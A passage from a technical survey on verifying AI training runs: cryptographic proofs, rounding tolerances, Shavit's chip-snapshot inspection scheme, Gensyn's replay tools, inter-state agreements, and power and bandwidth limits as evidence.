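A prover who claimed 12 instead of 11 would have to send a different line in the first step, such as 8x + 2. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the verifier misses the false claim in that step only if it picks that point. The verifier draws from a range of about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so this practically never happens. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 such rounds. For functions such as exponentials, the prover instead shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

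Cryptographic proofs of training depend on exact equality, so they use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. The order of addition doesn't affect the result with these numbers. It can change the result with floating-point numbers, so the prover first has to convert the training to whole numbers.

### The gap between the proof and the run

The usual conversion multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds the result to an integer. With a scale of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, the smallest change in a weight is about 0.00003. A gradient of 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.01 calls for a change of 0.00001, which rounds to zero, so the weight stays the same. A larger scale reduces the rounding error but makes the proof slower. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proved training steps of a small image classifier on one picture at a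 time. Proving time roughly doubled with each extra binary digit, from 48 seconds at a scale of 2¹² to 328 seconds at 2¹⁵.

At the larger scale, models fine-tuned in this arithmetic were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than models fine-tuned in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The loss can depend heavily on details of the conversion. Rounding every division down instead of to the nearest number lowered classifiers' accuracy on a standard set of pictures by about 10 percentage points.

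A developer can avoid a mismatch by training in the proof's arithmetic. The proof then describes exactly the model that the developer delivers, and the verifier needs no tolerance. But AI chips are fast at low-precision floating point, and developers of large models are unlikely to give that up. If they train in the usual way and prove a whole-number version of the run, the proved weights will differ slightly from the delivered ones. The verifier then needs a tolerance to decide whether the two models are close enough, and the prover can use that tolerance as before.

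Where the proof does fit the run, it can support claims that a loose weight comparison cannot. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used their system for a copyright audit, in which the developer proves that no picture in a secret training set resembles a rights holder's picture. They estimated that auditing a set of 1,020 flower pictures would cost $108.

### The largest models so far

Cryptographic proofs of full training, in which every weight can change, have so far covered only small models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that *zkDL* (2023) produced proofs for image networks with tens of millions of parameters. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Kaizen (2024) proved training steps of a simplified image classifier with 10 million parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put Kaizen's proving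 time at about 15 minutes per step.

The largest training step with a proof was for a 13-billion-parameter language model, but nearly all of that model stayed fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used low-rank adapters, a form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one and trains only the thin ones. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, adapters of width 8 have 80,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million. The proof still has to cover the computation through the whole model. For one text, proving took 249 seconds on an A100, plus 554 seconds to commit to the numbers involved. Verification took less than 4 seconds.

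*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs for adapters and combines those of 10,000 steps into one, which a laptop can check in 0.13 seconds. The systems cover quite different things, so their times aren't directly comparable:

| System | What one proof covers | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | One adapter step on one text | 13 billion, mostly fixed | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
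| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One adapter step on 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's loss on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving an adapter step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Proving one step of the largest model takes 249 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one chip, not counting commitments. Memory is also a limit, because proving one adapter step of a 7-billion-parameter model goes through about 2.9 terabytes in total. This fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

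Proofs for running finished models are more advanced than proofs for training. The largest such proof in the survey by Xia and colleagues covers the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, at 53 tokens per second on one chip. Unlike training, running a model doesn't involve a backward pass or thousands of consecutive updates.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. The proof doesn't cover training, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long training took. But two models trained on different data can have the same loss, so the proof is only weak evidence of which data the developer used.

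### Proofs that tolerate rounding

Cryptographers are also trying to build the tolerance into the proof. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) replaces each exact comparison in sum-check with an approximate one, so both parties can use ordinary floating-point numbers.

This means a false claim can pass if its error shrinks below the tolerance over several rounds. In the example above, suppose the prover claims 11.01 instead of 11 and sends the line 7.01x + 2. If the verifier picks x = 0.3, the error shrinks from 0.01 to 0.003. Another lucky pick in the next round could bring it below the tolerance. In exact arithmetic, a claim stays false unless its error becomes exactly zero. Bitan and colleagues prove that a large error is unlikely to shrink this far if the tolerance is small enough. The guarantee weakens with every round, so longer sums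 need more precise arithmetic.

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extended the method from single sums to whole computations with many layers of additions and multiplications. Their proof uses two error thresholds, measured from the exact answer. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose error is within the smaller threshold and very probably rejects any result whose error exceeds the larger one, with no guarantee for results in between.

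The number of extra digits sufficient for the proof grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Each training step builds on the last, which makes a whole run a very deep computation, so proving it all at once would need enormous precision. Proving each step separately would avoid this, but the small errors permitted in each step could then add up. Both papers are theoretical, and neither method has yet produced a proof of a neural network's training.

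### A proposal for frontier training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design for the largest training runs that would prove the chips' own floating-point arithmetic. It treats each floating-point number as three whole numbers (sign, exponent and fraction) and writes the rounding rules as equations between them. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. That is far too many for every operation in a large run, so the design checks random samples:

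1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the initial weights and a secret description of the model.
2. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. Devices under the auditor's control record the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
3. The auditor picks a step, a set of results and some random entries in it.
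4. The developer reruns that step and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed weights and data. The auditor sees only the proof.

If the proof covers 4,605 random entries of a matrix, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of the matrix's entries is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But a single altered entry in a matrix of 25 million would go undetected 99.98 percent of the time. The proof is exact for the entries it covers, but sampling can miss small tampering, just as it can when a verifier reruns random segments.

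The design tolerates no rounding differences, so the developer must be able to repeat each step bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that deterministic training would add 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the cost and hashing another 0.5 to 1.5 percent. For a model with 405 billion parameters and a budget of $100 million, the two would add $2 million to $10 million. The developer of such a model would also need 81 terabytes of storage to keep the weights from the last 100 steps. The cost estimate doesn't hold for runs that split single matrix multiplications across chips, a common arrangement for large models. Existing deterministic settings for the traffic between those chips cut its speed by 64 to 89 percent.

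The proposed equations also don't match the arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix units. The equations add products one at a time and round each result to the nearest representable number, as the floating-point standard prescribes, while the matrix units add several products at once and cut off surplus digits. Unless the equations reproduce the hardware's behavior for each generation of chip, an honest developer's results won't satisfy them. The findings of Badash and colleagues could supply the right rules for two generations, but more complicated rules may take more equations.

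Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is possible within about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The first version would exclude reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. They say DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models. They consider a proof of the backward pass the riskiest step and say that nobody has demonstrated one for a million parameters or more. Since *zkDL* and Kaizen have passed that size with whole numbers, this can only be true for the chips' own arithmetic, which the design depends on.

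## Proposed and working systems that rely on retraining checks

In most experiments so far, one research team acted as both prover and verifier, and nobody doubted that the record came from a real run. A regulator can't assume this. A developer could secretly train a forbidden model and hand over a perfect record of some other run, and retraining would confirm that record without revealing the forbidden model. An enforcement system therefore has to link the records to the chips.

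### Shavit's scheme

Shavit proposed a way to do this in 2023. The claim to check is that none of the prover's monitored chips took part in a large training run that broke the rules. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware on each chip briefly freezes it, copies the weights in its memory to storage that the prover controls, and computes their hash.
2. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
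3. The verifier picks chips at random from a register of who owns which chip. An inspector checks each chip's serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
4. For every hash, the prover reports the hash of a training transcript that accounts for the snapshot.
5. In a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, the prover supplies the snapshot and the transcript. Both must match their hashes exactly.
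6. The cluster retrains some segments and checks that the transcript leads to weights close to the snapshot. It then tests whether the run followed the rules, for example on total computing power, training data or the finished model's abilities.

The moments are random because the prover could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

The hash commits the prover to the exact contents of the chip's memory, including the effects of chip noise, so the prover can't later invent a snapshot to suit an innocent transcript. The prover can meet this exact requirement because it only has to keep a file, not compute the same numbers again. The tolerance applies only after the snapshot has matched the hash, to the distance between that snapshot and the weights the verifier recomputes.

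The tolerance also helps when a random interruption catches the chip halfway through an update, with some weights new and others still old. Comparing hashes of recomputed weights would fail in that case, but a tolerance can allow for the difference made by part of one step. Shavit doesn't specify the size of the tolerance, except that it must be small and depend on the chip noise and the number of steps.

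If the retraining check works, one snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so the number of inspections depends on how many chips the run uses. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. A chip that takes part in a 30-day run then has at least one snapshot of it with a probability of

1 − e⁻³ ≈ 0.95

If the run uses a share q of the prover's chips, each inspection finds such a snapshot with probability 0.95q. The table shows how many inspections are needed for a 90 percent chance of catching a 30-day run if the prover owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips.

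| Size of the run | Operations | Chips in use for 30 days | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 121 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 987 | 2,980 |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3,830 | 771 |
| Projected trillion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 49,000 | 60 |

Large runs are much easier to catch than small ones. Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232 inspectors in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

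### What remains hard in Shavit's scheme

The trusted cluster has to protect the developer's secrets, so it has no connection to the outside world. It also has to be able to repeat the developer's training, and Shavit expects such clusters to be difficult to maintain. If its chips differ from the developer's, retraining produces larger errors even when the developer is honest, and the verifier needs a looser tolerance. Shavit suggests that the verifier could instead ask the developer to recompute extra checkpoints between two recorded ones in its own data center. A developer with a false transcript might be unable to produce a plausible series. The trusted cluster would then only have to check the extra checkpoints.

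A single chip also holds only part of a large model's weights. The verifier can't retrain that part alone, because its gradients depend on the rest of the network. The prover therefore supplies full checkpoints, but the chip's hash covers only the part it holds, so a forger could try to invent the rest. Shavit argues that this is probably as hard as forging a whole transcript, since the invented weights would need a believable training history and would have to send the right signals to the genuine part at every step. This has not been proven. Sampling several chips from the same run should help, because one transcript must then match all their snapshots.

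Some problems arise before any retraining. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, but different programs store them in different places. The same chips also run climate models and other work that the rules don't cover, and nobody had a reliable way to tell such work from training. Shavit would exempt some chips for this reason, so the guarantee covers only the chips the prover agrees to have monitored. On those chips, even small experiments need a transcript, because an unexplained hash could come from a large training run.

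The prover pays for the interruptions and for storing checkpoints, which may take up terabytes each. Inspections and the trusted cluster cost extra. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent, and hopes for cheaper tests that would show when retraining is worth the expense. The whole scheme has been proposed but not built.

Trusted hardware could make retraining unnecessary by certifying a run while it happens. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, present a working prototype that uses the security chips found on most server motherboards. These chips record hashes of the software, the training data and the resulting weights, so a verifier doesn't have to set a tolerance. But the prototype handled only fine-tuning on public data, and no outsider had audited it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*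 (2026) identifies scale as the main limitation of a related technology, in which a processor keeps a computation secret and certifies it. Current versions for AI chips don't support work spread over several chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines the two approaches for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a secret model. The company trains on ordinary chips and gives the customer hashes of the values passed between blocks of layers. The customer later picks a block and a range of steps, and secure hardware recomputes only that block for those steps, so it can be much smaller than the system that did the training.

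### A public trust for training data

Retraining checks could also enforce a contract that limits what data a company trains on. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would collect training data from the internet and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue. Part of the money would support artists and others whose work the models draw on. Each licensee would promise to train only on the trust's data, because the trust would have little bargaining power if companies quietly added their own.

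To check this promise, the trust would use proof-of-learning with the licensed data. The retrained segments would have to match the company's checkpoints "up to some pre-specified tolerance", for which the proposal gives no figure. The trust could probably accept a fairly loose tolerance. Chan and colleagues note that a few data points hardly affect a model's performance, so the trust mainly needs to detect the use of bulk data. By the estimate given earlier, replacing a tenth of the examples causes a relative error of about 0.45, which is easy to see. An individual artist could not use such a check to find out whether a company used one particular picture.

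The trust would pay for the retraining, which Chan and colleagues expect to be expensive if it has many licensees. They suggest that royalties could help fund the trust. Its staff would also see the companies' weights, so they or an outside firm would have to do the work under a legal duty of secrecy.

Passing the check wouldn't stop a company from training the approved model further on private data and releasing that version. If a cloud provider runs the model, it can check that the hash of the weights matches the hash the trust approved. If the company uses its own machines, the trust can send secret test questions and compare the answer probabilities with those of the approved model, which requires a second tolerance. The trust needs a copy of the approved weights to do this. Like Shavit's scheme, the data trust is only a proposal.

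### Gensyn and the market for strangers' computers

Gensyn, the company behind Verde and *OPEN-1B*, has come closest to running retraining checks as a business. It wants to let anyone rent out computing power, from data centers to laptops, so clients need to check that a stranger's machine did the work they ordered. Verde requires an exact match, because its mathematical operators produce bit-for-bit identical results on machines that run them correctly. Arun and colleagues describe the burden on suppliers as light because suppliers only store and hash checkpoints, but this leaves out the slower arithmetic and the second machine that has to repeat the work.

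In December 2025, Gensyn reported that its test network had trained more than two million models for 165,000 users. The network's applications included one for reinforcement learning over the internet and another, built on Verde, for evaluating models. By late November 2026, according to Gensyn's developer documentation, the company no longer maintained the training applications and ran no official training groups. Its flagship product is a platform for information markets, described in The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026).

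Gensyn's current verification tool covers only inference. It runs models of up to 72 billion parameters and gives the user a receipt, which someone else can check by rerunning the job on different hardware. Ortega, Decker and Boneville, in *Introducing REE*, point out that a receipt ties an output to a model and its inputs but doesn't show that the model is correct. The receipt also doesn't show how the model was trained.

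There appear to be no published error rates or dispute counts from Gensyn's network, or from any other running system that checks training by repeating it. Gensyn could have measured how often honest suppliers fail across its two million trained models, but the announcement gives only usage figures. The closest thing to an error report is a warning in the verification tool's documentation that some honest receipts from version 0.5.0 may fail under the current version, because version 0.6.0 changed the last bits of one routine's results. Users can avoid these false rejections by checking old receipts with the old software.

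*OPEN-1B* is a real training run that outsiders can check. Its claim is that the published weights came from the published data and recipe, step by step. Gensyn released the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a program that replays any single step on NVIDIA chips, ordinary processors or Apple computers. Two design choices make this possible on such different machines:

- The order of the data depends only on the seed and the list of data files, and not on how many chips share the work. One home computer therefore gets the same batches as the original cluster.
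- Where chips handle a number differently, all of them follow the least capable one. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so the software makes the other chips do so too.

Gensyn did the slow training, and volunteers audit it by checking one step each. If they choose steps at random, some steps get several checks and others get none. When the number of checks equals the number of steps, about 37 percent of the steps are still unchecked. With three times as many checks, the share falls to 5 percent. Assigning steps to volunteers would avoid these gaps, but someone would still have to confirm that they did the work. This kind of audit also requires everything to be public, which most commercial developers would refuse.

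### Agreements between countries

A state that wants to cheat has more money and skill than a dishonest supplier, and it controls the buildings where the chips are. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 therefore move the recording devices out of the chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The prover must then show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. As in Shavit's scheme, the hashes are recorded before the prover explains its work, but the verifier doesn't have to trust the chips' firmware. The proposal relies on other methods to replay the work, and it can't detect chips in an undeclared building.

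Cankaya worked out a replay check for models in use and argues that the replay should be exact, because small variations in a model's output can carry hidden messages even when the verifier records all the traffic. A verifier who tolerates chip noise has to accept those variations, and a cheating state can plausibly blame them on the noise, an excuse that exact replay removes. The cryptographic design for training by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also requires the developer to repeat its steps bit for bit. In both designs, the prover has to record how it ran its work precisely enough for a replay, and either the verifier needs more complicated software or the prover has to produce proofs that take a lot of computation.

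No agreement between countries uses any of these systems. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready. If countries agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on one another with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to reopen.

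### When the model generates its own training data

A retraining check is simplest when the data exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training data therefore depend on the model's current weights, which rules out one of Shavit's defenses, in which the chips log a hash of all the training batches at the start.

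The prover could commit in stages instead. Before training, it would publish hashes of the questions, the scoring program and the random seeds. During training, it would hash each batch of answers and scores before using them to update the weights. The transcript would also have to identify which version of the weights produced each answer. Storing the answers is not the main difficulty, since a billion answers of 1,000 tokens take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes per token, compared with 12 terabytes for a single checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model with Adam's averages.

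With this record, the verifier can re-execute the weight updates as usual, but that only shows that the prover trained on the recorded answers. The verifier also has to check that the model generated those answers, because otherwise the prover could pass off any text as the model's output.

Approximate checks leave the prover a surprising amount of freedom to choose the answers it trains on. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, honest machines with the same seed agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens. If they disagree on 2 percent, a 1,000-token answer contains about 20 places where chip noise could explain a different choice. With two acceptable tokens at each place, the prover could choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of the answer and train on the one that suits it best. A statistical test over many answers might detect this if the prover did it often. The prover has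 even more freedom if the verifier had to retrain from an earlier checkpoint and so has only an approximate copy of the weights that generated the answer.

Exact replay solves this problem for a model that uses no outside tools. The questions, seeds and starting weights then determine every answer, so committing to them at the start also fixes the data that training will produce. This doesn't work when the model uses outside tools, such as a web search, whose results may change. According to Gensyn's documentation, a run with tools is reproducible only if the application records their exact outputs and feeds them back in. A dishonest prover could make up those outputs, so to catch this the verifier needs an independent record of what came into the data center, such as the hashed traffic in the proposals for international agreements.

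### The case for relying on other evidence

If an agreement bans large training runs altogether, the verifier doesn't need to know how anyone trained a model. It only has to make sure that the chips aren't being used for such runs, and physical limits may be enough for that. A model in use needs fixed weights and a prompt, and even a million-token prompt is only a few megabytes. A training step for a trillion-parameter model needs the current weights and the optimizer's averages, which are millions of times as much data as that prompt.

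Slow connections between groups of chips would hinder training far more than running a trained model. At 10 megabytes per second, sending one gradient for a model with a trillion weights takes about 28 hours, even at one byte per weight. The verifier could enforce a limit on connection speed without repeating any training, setting a tolerance or seeing the developer's weights.

Power consumption is another kind of evidence. Every operation uses energy, so the energy a data center draws limits how much computing it can have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computing from power measurements, which sensors outside the chips could take in existing data centers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current an NVIDIA H200 draws to check what kind of work it is doing. The paper's recordings include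 training hidden inside declared use of a model.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, the plan would first verify that data centers only run permitted models, and add verified training later.

Lui agrees that checking training is harder, but replies that it would allow some training to continue, and warns against putting most of the effort into the easier goal. Developers can also weaken the physical limits by training with compressed updates that they send only occasionally. Compressing the gradient a hundredfold would cut the 28 hours to 17 minutes.

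Physical limits reveal almost nothing about the content of training, which is a stronger reason not to rely on them alone. Shavit points out that training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. A verifier can't use a power meter to distinguish a run on medical texts from a run on cyberattack tools. If an agreement permits training on some data and forbids it on other data, the verifier needs evidence about the run itself, from retraining, a cryptographic proof or trusted hardware. Retraining can't show what undeclared chips are doing, so the verifier would still need physical limits after it started approving individual runs.
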